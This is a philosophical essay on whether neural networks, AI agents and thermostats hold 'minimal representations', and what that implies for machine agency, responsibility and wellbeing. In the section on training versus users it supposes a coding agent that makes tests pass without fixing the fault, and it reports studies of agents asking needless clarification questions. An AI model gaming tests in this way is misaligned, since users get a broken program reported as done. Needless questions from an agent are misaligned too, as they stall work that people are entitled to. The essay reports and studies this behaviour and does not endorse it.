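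They also argue that dispositions don't have the effects we expect beliefs to have. A disposition's causal basis might have those effects, but if the basis of a belief consists of mental representations, they say, it is unclear why the theory should still count as dispositional. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, answers that we can properly say a glass broke "because it was fragile", so explaining an action by a belief doesn't show that beliefs are hidden causes. He adds that if we define belief by the architecture of human minds, we can't ask whether differently built creatures have beliefs. His example is a robot nursing assistant that goes to the drawer where it left some pills, although someone has moved them. He would describe it as having a *belief\**, which is like a belief but doesn't imply that the robot is conscious.

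His reply allows talk of beliefs to be useful without any matching inner states, but it doesn't explain how a particular belief produces a particular action. The minimal notion does better here, because it identifies the representation with an inner state that helps to cause the action. But Schwitzgebel raises a problem for theories of this kind in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), where he asks which of the many nearly equivalent representations a person might have stored caused a given action. This question is easy to answer for the standard thermostat, which has only one strip, but not for a complicated system. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments can sometimes tell us what is stored. For example, they predict that someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets will confirm it faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127,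 which they have to infer.

Another of their examples is harder for the deflationist. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when asked to select the spades and clubs from a pack of cards than when asked to select the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of what people represent, since only the second task requires representing negation.

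Under the minimal notion, a state represents the condition that its actions suit, and that condition is the same for both groups. The deflationist can say that the two groups have the same content in different vehicles, and that the negations make one vehicle slower to use. This answer seems reasonable, but it relies on vehicles having parts that combine, and the definition doesn't yet explain what makes one of those parts stand for "not".

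## Applying the test to neural networks and AI agents

A neural network has no part as easy to pick out as a thermostat's strip. It is a long calculation controlled by a huge set of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts. For each input, the network computes other numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The activations change with the input and lead to the output, so they are the natural candidates for vehicles. But a pattern of activations is a minimal representation only if it varies with some condition and disposes the network to do something suitable. Researchers need a different method to check each requirement.

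### Reading a state and moving it

A *probe* is a separate classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. To test whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, researchers record that layer's activations for many sentences and train the probe to classify each sentence as English or French from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it.

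In an *intervention*, researchers change some of the network's activations while it is running and check whether the output changes. Pushing the thermostat's strip with a finger is a similar test. If the furnace starts even though the room is warm, the strip controls the furnace. Pushing the needle of a separate wall thermometer would not affect the heating.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. A powerful probe may work out something that the network itself can't, so researchers usually keep probes small and simple. Even a simple probe may detect the wrong condition. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement but much worse on negated versions, and some did worse than chance. They had apparently learned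 to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the first set of examples. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a proof that the number of possible accidental correlations of this kind increases as models grow.

Interventions can mislead too. If either of two states is enough to produce an output, changing one may have no effect even though both play a part. A very strong intervention on a state may also have effects that the state never has in ordinary use. Someone could start a furnace by hitting the thermostat's case hard enough to jolt the strip against its contact, but this wouldn't show that the case represents the cold.

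### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules.

At its best, the trained model produced legal moves 99.99% of the time. Li's group also trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and its moves in ordinary games were still legal 99.98% of the time. So the model can't have been looking up positions from its training data. These results are evidence only about behaviour, but the minimal notion requires an inner state.

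The group then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. There was no physical board, so the activations varied with the position that the moves would have produced. This satisfies the requirement that a state vary with a condition outside it, but it doesn't yet show that the model used the information. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and then compute the position on its own.

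The third step was to edit the activations so that the probe would read a square differently, and then see which moves the model predicted. The predictions changed to suit the edited board, even where this made them illegal in the actual game. Like the thermostat with a candle under it, the model did what would have suited a different situation. The minimal notion requires this result, because it shows that the state disposes the model to produce moves that suit the board the state stands for.

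Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked if it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a square from "yours" to "mine" again changed the predicted moves to match. But late in a game, the model often computed its move before it had computed the board. Yetman explains that by then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model hardly needs the rest of the board. The same kind of state can therefore be useful in one part of a game but have little or no use in another.

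In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules, each of which covers only some board positions. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make its behaviour less like that of a mind, which would apply a few general principles. The finding is less of a problem for the minimal notion of representation. A thermostat's strip that touched a thousand contacts would still represent the temperature if each contact triggered a suitable response. But the finding does count against the claim that the model represents the *rules* of Othello, since carrying out a rule doesn't require representing it.

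### Where is the Eiffel Tower?

*Causal tracing*, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses interventions to look for the internal states a model uses to recall a single fact. A language model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" will normally continue with "Paris". The researchers add random noise to the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer does so. They then restore the original activations one place at a time and see which of them bring back "Paris". Meng's group also changed weights at places found this way so that a model's outputs placed the tower in Rome.

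The results are fragile. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found that edits of this kind fail to spread to related facts. For example, a model that now puts the tower in Rome might still recommend it to someone planning a weekend in France. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that locating a fact by tracing need not show where to edit it. If a state only disposes a model to complete one sentence in a certain way, it suits a much narrower condition than the location of the tower. To show that a state represents the location, researchers would have to change the state and find suitable changes in the model's directions, travel advice and answers about France.

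### Needless questions

Experiments on more recent models show how large the gap can be between the information a model has and the information it uses. Zavattari and colleagues studied AI agents' tendency to ask for clarification when a request is already clear. The agent sees three items and a one-line request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears in identical wording with two sets of items, one that makes it clear and one that makes it ambiguous. Of the five open models tested, which had between 2 and 14 billion weights, four asked a needless question in 84–90% of the clear cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

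Probes trained on the activations just before the agent replied could detect whether the request was ambiguous and whether the agent was about to ask for clarification. The researchers then changed each signal in turn.

- **The decision to ask.** They shifted the activations along the single direction that predicted a question. This turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Shifts in random directions changed at most 1 case in 74.
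- **Whether the request was ambiguous.** In the two models where they tried it, making the activations read "clear" even more strongly removed at most 1 question in 74. Making them read "ambiguous" when the agent had been about to act produced one question in 25 attempts.

The first result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the random shifts were milder than the shifts that produced the headline figures. At the milder strength, shifts along the decision direction changed only 12–20% of cases in four of the models and 75% in Phi-4, which is still far more than the random shifts changed.

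In four of the models, a state that tracks ambiguity is correct even when the agent goes on to ask. In the two that the researchers tested, this state seems to have no effect on whether the agent asks, like a thermometer on the outside of a thermostat's case. The state that does control asking has the opposite problem. One model asked about roughly 93% of ambiguous requests but also about 84% of clear ones, so its decision to ask hardly varies with ambiguity. So neither state is a minimal representation of ambiguity for the decision whether to ask, though the model may also hold the same information elsewhere and use it there.

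Zavattari and colleagues also built a device that uses the neglected information. It reads both probes and intervenes only when one indicates that the request is clear and the other indicates that the agent is about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 new requests on one model, the number of times a simulated supervisor had to correct the agent fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. Instructing the agent not to ask unnecessary questions made matters worse in all three runs. Adding the device to the model is like connecting a mercury thermometer to a relay with two wires. On the minimal notion of representation, the state that tracks ambiguity now represents ambiguity for the larger system, although nothing in the model has changed.

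### Emotion concepts in Claude

In other cases, the model does use a state that a probe can read. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion to find a direction for that emotion. They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess that is based on wins and losses.

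Activities that produced more "blissful" activations tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced more "hostile" activations tended to score lower (−0.74). These correlations alone don't show that the activations affect the model's choices. The researchers then added one emotion's direction to the activations for half of the activities and repeated the choices. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would be chosen about 77% of the time over one it was previously level with. Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most (a correlation of 0.85).

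That last figure makes it less likely that the researchers had merely disrupted the model. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything, and the deflationist would say the same of any minimal representation. It is harder to say what these choices suit, because the purpose of preferring one activity to another isn't obvious.

### Is producing text a way of acting?

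Choosing "A" or "B" may also seem too minor to count as an action. Goldstein and Levinstein treat action and representation as separate questions. They argue that language models have robust inner representations by the standards of several philosophical theories, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

They don't think being confined to text is a serious obstacle. People do a great deal by writing, and we wouldn't deny that someone had beliefs and desires just because they could only communicate by text. The deflationist can agree, since they already accept that a program that displays advice is disposed to advise.

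Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence from games is weaker. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that an early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the other role. A later version didn't change its offers, but asked for less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory. The results show that earlier play affects later play, but a model could produce the same shifts by imitating what people tend to write after seeing both sides of a bargain, without the shifts serving any goal.

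They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to one goal. One reply is that each conversation creates a different agent, so a model playing chess on Tuesday needn't share any goals with the same model writing poetry on Monday. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behavior.

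The minimal notion allows some variation in the actions a state leads to, since a thermostat's strip also leads to different actions when someone moves the selector from "heat" to "cool". The state must, however, make a regular contribution when the rest of the situation is held fixed. Researchers can test this by making the same intervention in many settings. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examines models whose advice leans towards their own opinions. It reports that pushing the activations against a model's own side changed the advice in all five domains tested, though one model's advice barely changed.

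### Agents that use tools

An agent with tools receives feedback on its actions, unlike a language model that answers a single question. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent edits a file, runs the test, reads the error message, and keeps editing until the test passes. Its output changes the files, and the changed files affect its next input, just as the furnace warms the room and the room warms the thermostat's strip. This kind of feedback could give a machine a goal that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The agent can also reach the same result through quite different edits, whereas a thermostat with only a furnace has just one way to warm the room.

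Goldstein and Levinstein call the abilities of AI agents striking new evidence, because the agents divide a task into parts, follow long plans and change them when they fail. They also give three reasons for caution. The user supplies the goal, an agent may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its dispositions come from two kinds of training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions, which may conflict. The first two reasons should worry a deflationist less than someone looking for beliefs and desires, because a deflationist may already accept that a thermostat has representations, though a householder sets its goal and it remembers nothing. The third raises the question of whether an agent has a unified purpose, which a list of its representations won't answer.

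It is also less clear where an agent's vehicles are. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It wrote out some reasoning before each of 3,194 moves. The researchers used probes to estimate what the activations indicated about the state of the grid, and they inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose. They then calculated a *belief–action gap* for each move:

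gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

They calculated both expected values from the probes' estimates. Suppose the probes indicate an 80% chance that the agent already has the key. Going to the door is worth 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't, and these values are reversed for going to the key's square. The expected values are therefore 0.8 for the door and 0.2 for the key's square, so if the agent heads for the key's square, the gap is 0.6.

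Before the reasoning, probes on the activations detected whether the agent had the key with 100% accuracy in states they hadn't been trained on. After it, their accuracy was 89.5%, and information about the agent's location became much less precise. Yet the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, so the moves fitted the information better even though the probes could read less of it. These figures need some care because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

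The interventions are more informative. When the researchers gave the model reasoning taken from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. Editing the activations had little effect. A deflationist would naturally conclude that the written reasoning is itself a vehicle, because it varies with the grid and disposes the agent to move in a certain direction. The reasoning is in English that people can read, but this doesn't make its content merely derived, because the agent uses it whether or not anyone reads it. Similarly, if someone replaced the coding agent's error message with "all tests passed", the agent would probably stop work on a program that was still broken.

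Activations can matter in agents too. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies three models that accept wrong results from a tool. It takes the difference between the models' activations after corrupted results and after correct ones, and adds that difference while the models work on 100 new problems. The models generally accepted fewer results, but their accuracy improved little, and when the most was added they did worse even when the tool was right. The added difference could still represent the tool's errors, because a state that represented "this result is wrong" ought to make a model reject good results when forced on, and rejecting a bad result doesn't supply a good one.

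Sometimes a probe predicts an agent's behaviour from a direction that does not affect that behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a direction that accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in how an agent handled risk, but changing it made no difference to how the agent handled risk. Interventions aimed at five supposedly different traits, such as autonomy, all mainly made the agent more or less inclined to act independently. This is some evidence of a broad disposition to act, but not of the five dispositions the researchers set out to find.

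### How much more than use?

Philosophers who study language models mostly agree that representation needs both information and use, but they disagree about what else it needs. Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023: the activations carry information about something, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the activations can misrepresent. According to *Representation in large language models*, she included the third because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure.

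Yetman doesn't require misrepresentation. On his account, a system represents a feature if:

1. some state carries information about the feature;
2. the system is able to exploit this information;
3. exploiting it enables *robust* behaviour related to the feature, which small changes in circumstances don't disrupt;
4. the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

Yetman requires robust behaviour, whereas others require success. A driver who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but she is still holding a map. This conflicts with the minimal notion, on which a thermostat wired backwards doesn't represent the temperature. The deflationist can reply that the map gets its content from the people who made it, while a machine's inner state may have no content apart from what it leads the machine to do. But Yetman's view has the advantage of letting us say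 that a badly trained network represents its input correctly and then responds to it badly.

Harding's third condition is harder to give up than Yetman suggests. *Use and usability* (2026) describes someone who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left of an object that is really to the right. Their inner state depends on what is in front of them as reliably as anyone else's, so the information it carries gives no reason by itself to call it mistaken. Adding use doesn't by itself provide a reason either, because the state also guides the arm.

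Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds a requirement about structure. For example, the activations for the names of colours are arranged a little like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams argues that such a likeness counts as representation only if the network's processing is sensitive to the relations between activations, and if the network succeeds at its task *because* those relations match relations in the world. As an example of such sensitivity, he cites Merullo and colleagues, who found that adding a particular set of numbers to a model's activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and that the same numbers turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The change had no effect in 37% of cases.

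The second requirement is difficult to test because text also has a structure. A model might match the way people write about capitals rather than the capitals themselves. The two sometimes differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit either the text or the capitals more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance. The deflationist needn't require every representation to have structure, but this is a good test of whether a model's states are about cities or only about words.

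### Training or users

Any such test needs a standard of success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is right if the model's task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to name the capital.

On Williams's account, a model's task depends on how it was trained. A model trained only to predict the next word has that task because its training rewarded prediction. Many models are trained further, with people comparing answers and a second network learning to reward the kind they prefer. People prefer true answers partly because they are true, so a model trained this way can acquire the task of answering correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein also think training can give a system functions, much as natural selection does.

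*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that functions come from what people design, deploy or use a system for. If a company uses a model to answer factual questions, the answer "Warsaw" is wrong, however the model was trained. An inner state gets its function by contributing to that use, even if nobody knows it exists. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. Certain minerals made it durable by forming plates that resist cracking, so on this view forming those plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them.

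Harding stipulates the task. An engineer with a particular application in mind can reasonably do this, but stipulating a task can't determine what a state represents for the machine.

The argument from Roman concrete shows that people can give functions to parts they know nothing about. It also explains why engineers care more about what a model does for them now than about how it was trained. But if users determine the function, the same state in a single model could be correct in one conversation and mistaken in another, for example when one person asks factual questions and another wants help writing period dialogue. A critic of machine agency will also say that the content still comes from people.

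The choice between these standards can matter in practice for a coding agent. Suppose its training rewarded programs that pass their tests, but its user wants a program that works. The agent finds a way to pass the tests without fixing the fault, and stops. The state that made it stop was wrong by the user's standard but right by the standard of training. It was also right by the standard of feedback, because the agent was working until the tests passed. A deflationist who wants what the agent represents to be independent of its user will have to say that the agent made no mistake.

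## Agency, responsibility and moral status

Cibralic and Mattingly think the minimal notion, which also describes thermostats, is enough to justify attributing actions to AI systems, as well as ownership of those actions and responsibility for them. Responsibility matters most to them because they believe attributing it to AI systems gives a new way to look at what philosophers call the *responsibility gap*.

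### The responsibility gap

According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), when a simple machine causes harm, we typically hold its operator responsible, and sometimes its manufacturer if the machine departed from its specification. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn don't fit this practice, because it is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough. The manufacturer of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it ends up following, and the operator may not know what those rules are. Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and senseless to blame the weapon.

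Assigning responsibility for harm caused by an AI system can leave the victims with nobody to blame, or make somebody take the blame for events they couldn't control. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics who have considered the matter still think responsibility must always rest with a human being.

Suppose a company sells a heating controller that learns to save fuel. In one house, it has learned that if nobody moves in the living room by 10 a.m., everyone is out. In January, the woman who lives there spends three days in bed with flu. The controller leaves the heating off, the house cools to 12 °C, and she ends up in hospital. No engineer wrote the rule about the living room, and her son, who installed the controller, followed the instructions.

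Cibralic and Mattingly distinguish *finding* an agent responsible from *holding* it responsible. The first means establishing that the agent is the one responsible, and the second means responding accordingly, for example by blaming it or making it pay. They think we have to be clear about the first before we can resolve the responsibility gap.

In the case of the cold house, the finding might be that the motion sensor worked, and that the controller had a state that varied with movement in the living room and disposed it to leave the heating off. If that state had been different, the heating would have come on, so the controller let the house get cold. Whether to hold the controller responsible is a separate question. It has no money and nobody would gain anything by scolding it, but a court could make the company pay instead. We already separate these questions when a toddler breaks a neighbour's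 window. We find that the child did it and send the bill to the parents.

But the toddler example also shows the problem with this solution. We judge that the child caused the damage without blaming the child for it. If "responsible" means only that the controller caused the harm, Matthias can agree, since he never doubted that learning machines cause things. But he was asking who deserves blame, and the controller would need much more than a state that disposes it to leave the heating off to deserve blame.

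Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that there is no gap because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology, as it has to other changes. In the heating case, the family can demand an explanation from the company, and the company can change how its controllers learn. That would close the gap for someone who wants the harm explained and not repeated, but perhaps not for someone who wants to know who deserves to feel guilty.

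Others deny the gap for the opposite reason. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the gap only seems to exist because people attribute partial agency to machines. On its view, the capacity to govern oneself by norms is all or nothing, and AI systems built to optimise lack it. Responsibility therefore falls more heavily than before on designers, deployers and operators. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap reduces either to the old problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any one of them, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible.

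The heating case seems to support these critics. The engineers couldn't have predicted the rule about the living room, but they could have predicted that a controller might mistake a sick person for an empty house, and they could have stopped it from letting the temperature fall below 16 °C. Matthias's argument depends on harms that nobody could have guarded against even in this general way. Such harms may exist, but they are probably rarer than harms that nobody predicted in detail.

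### The thermostat and the cold room

If a minimal representation is enough for responsibility, learning doesn't come into it. Return to the standard thermostat with a candle under it, in a room at 12 °C:

1. If a system's minimal representations explain what it does, then it acts.
2. A system that acts owns its actions and can be found responsible for them.
3. The state of the thermostat's strip is a minimal representation, and it explains why the furnace stayed off.
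4. So the thermostat can be found responsible for the cold room.

The second premise connects agency to responsibility. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019), in *AI, Agency and Responsibility*, give this connection as one reason talk of machine agency is controversial. If computer programs are agents, it seems they could also be moral agents and bear responsibility when things go wrong.

Ownership is the easier half of the premise. A marionette doesn't own its movements, because we explain each one by the puppeteer's thoughts about that particular movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this point to distinguish things that have mental states from things that don't, but it is also a reasonable test of ownership. The thermostat owns its switching in this thin sense, because it can turn on the furnace at three in the morning without anyone thinking about the furnace.

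Responsibility is harder, and a deflationist could respond to the conclusion in three ways.

One response is to accept this as harmless. People say that frost was responsible for a burst pipe without blaming the frost. Cibralic and Mattingly seem to take this line about thermostats, which they count as causally responsible for what they do. Johnson and Verdicchio's main case suggests that finding a system causally responsible needn't excuse anyone. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut its emissions until the test was over. On the minimal notion, a state of that software represented the test. We can say that the software was responsible for the misleading results and still blame the people who wanted them to be misleading. Johnson and Verdicchio describe the case as a combination of the software's causal contribution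 and human intentions.

Frost can be causally responsible for something without representing anything. If the thermostat has only causal responsibility, then, we didn't need the minimal notion of representation to establish it. The notion can still help us decide which person to look for. If a candle heated a working strip, the thermostat misrepresented the room, and we ask who left the candle there. If a spark welded the strip to its contact, the thermostat had stopped representing the room, and we ask about the manufacturer. But this doesn't show that the thermostat is responsible in a sense that would help with Matthias's problem.

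A deflationist might instead keep the minimal notion for representation and add conditions for responsible agency, such as Shea's unity of purpose. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) names four capacities that a moral agent needs: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that none of them requires consciousness, which a deflationist would probably welcome. But meeting the minimal notion shows at most that a system can act, and the thermostat lacks the other three capacities.

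In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a different kind of condition for autonomous agency. An agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They argue that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. The thermostat also fails the first two, because heating the room doesn't build or maintain the thermostat, and its norm comes from the householder.

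These are all tests that a system passes or fails. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook instead rates systems on eight dimensions, such as goal-directedness, learning, flexibility and *reflexivity*, the ability to reflect on one's own goals and reasons. His example is a neural network that recommends videos and learns to maximise the time people spend watching. It scores high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, but very low on reflexivity. This helps to explain why a system can be an agent without being blameworthy. It can be good at pursuing a goal but have almost no ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing, and that ability seems to matter most when we blame someone.

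Finally, a critic can argue in reverse that, because thermostats are not responsible for anything, minimal representations are not enough for action. This inference is too hasty, because almost everyone agrees that dogs and small children act, yet we don't hold them responsible as we do adults. The thermostat example instead refutes the second premise, at least if "responsible" means more than "a cause". It therefore counts against Cibralic and Mattingly's claim that their account of representation is enough for attributing responsibility, but not against the account itself. Adding conditions is the best of the three responses, although these conditions will then provide most of the explanation of responsibility.

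### Whether to speak of machine agency at all

Even if machines are agents in some thin sense, it might be better not to call them agents. Eloïse Soulier's *Should we speak of machine agency?* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026) argues against extending the concept to machines. According to her University of Hamburg page, her wider research is about how our conceptual choices shape the digital realities we live in. If we treat agency as a conceptual choice, someone who opposes extending it can accept the minimal definition and agree that thermostats meet it, and still argue that calling machines agents does harm.

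The most commonly raised harm concerns blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" subtly move control from people to the machine, and that in extreme cases companies could escape blame by pointing to their AI "agent". The maker of the heating controller, for example, would look less responsible if a headline said that the controller had decided to switch off the heating than if it said that the company had sold a controller with no minimum temperature.

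Deflationists can answer that finding a machine responsible is different from holding it responsible, so we can say what the controller did without excusing the company. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* shows one way to do this. It allows that machines have "artificial agency" and can exercise authority that people delegate to them, but it denies them moral agency and assigns responsibility to those who delegate and design. Careful writers can observe such distinctions, but it is less clear that jurors and newspaper readers will, especially since "responsible" means both "was the cause" and "is to blame". Deflationists who want to avoid the harm would do well to say what a machine did and why, and to use "responsible" only for people.

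There is also a case for calling machines agents. Crook points out that people recognise agents partly by their bodies and unprompted movements. A video recommender has no body and acts only when someone opens the site, so users may not notice it pursuing a goal that conflicts with their own, such as getting to bed on time. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but also warn that dismissing these models as mere statistical processors means disregarding their real capabilities and risks. Banning the word might therefore protect people from one mistake but expose them to another. Which mistake is worse is largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ between courts and people choosing what to watch.

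### From dispositions to wellbeing

Something has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. This is separate from responsibility, since a newborn baby has moral status but is responsible for nothing. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, in *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, likewise distinguish several kinds of agency from being a moral patient, something that others can wrong. So the thermostat's moral status would remain an open question even if it were responsible for the cold room.

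Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems may have *wellbeing*, which means that things can go well or badly for them. Their main examples are *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record, in English, what the agent has observed, wants and plans to do. Researchers put a group of them in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. One strand of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument goes roughly like this:

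1. On a dispositional theory such as Stalnaker's, to have beliefs and desires is to have the right dispositions to act.
2. Language agents have such dispositions, so on this theory they have beliefs and desires.
3. On a popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied.
4. So, if both theories are true, language agents have wellbeing.

They make similar arguments from other theories of mind and wellbeing. They claim that the possibility of AI wellbeing is serious enough to affect how we treat AI systems, but not that they have proved any system has it.

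The first premise applies to much simpler systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. A standard thermostat doesn't learn, but it responds to its surroundings in ways that promote its goal, so the theory seems to imply that it desires a room at 20 °C.

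Some versions of interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's intentional stance, might imply that thermometers have beliefs. Dennett and others reply that ascribing beliefs to a system must explain it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact, which excludes both thermometers and thermostats. Stalnaker's definitions contain no such requirement, so a dispositionalist who wants to exclude thermostats has to borrow it from interpretationism.

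Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also place systems on a spectrum of behavioural complexity, with simple sensors near microbes at one end and language agents close to adult humans at the other. They doubt that earthworms have beliefs, and think self-driving cars are much further from us than language agents are. This ordering is sensible, but it doesn't establish how complex a set of dispositions must be to count as a belief.

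Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a more helpful distinction from Chris Heathwood, between *genuine attraction* to something and a bare disposition to bring it about. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees to be off. The man doesn't want to hear anything, and it is hard to believe that each radio he turns on makes his life better. Heathwood concludes that only genuine attraction contributes to wellbeing. The thermostat is very like the man with the radios. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals, as the party planner arguably did and the thermostat can't.

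For minimal representations to bear on moral status by this route, then, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The system's minimal representations, perhaps together with other states, amount to beliefs and desires.
2. Satisfying desires of that kind is good for whoever has them.
3. Nothing else, such as consciousness, is needed for a thing to have wellbeing.
4. Anything that has wellbeing matters morally for its own sake.

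The minimal notion supplies none of these. It can't supply the first because it was designed to apply to states that are not mental. The second and fourth are claims about value, and a definition of representation doesn't include any. The third concerns consciousness, which the minimal notion leaves out, and this leaves open whether consciousness matters for anything else.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do argue for the third premise. They ask us to imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then to give it one constant experience, a blank white visual field. If its achievements and satisfied desires did nothing for its wellbeing before, they say, the white field shouldn't make the difference. This is a good argument against the idea that any experience is enough to make achievements and satisfied desires contribute to wellbeing. Someone who thinks wellbeing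 requires consciousness can reply that the experience has to be connected to them, for instance because the being cares how they turn out. For people who take that view, the important question is whether AI systems are or will be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) report in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient.

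Because we may never settle these questions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend extreme caution in how we treat AI systems. Their advice has some force for an agent that plans a party over several days and remembers who is coming, but almost none for a thermostat, because the first premise is so unlikely to be true of a thermostat. Both have minimal representations, so the reason for caution about the party planner must be something else about it.
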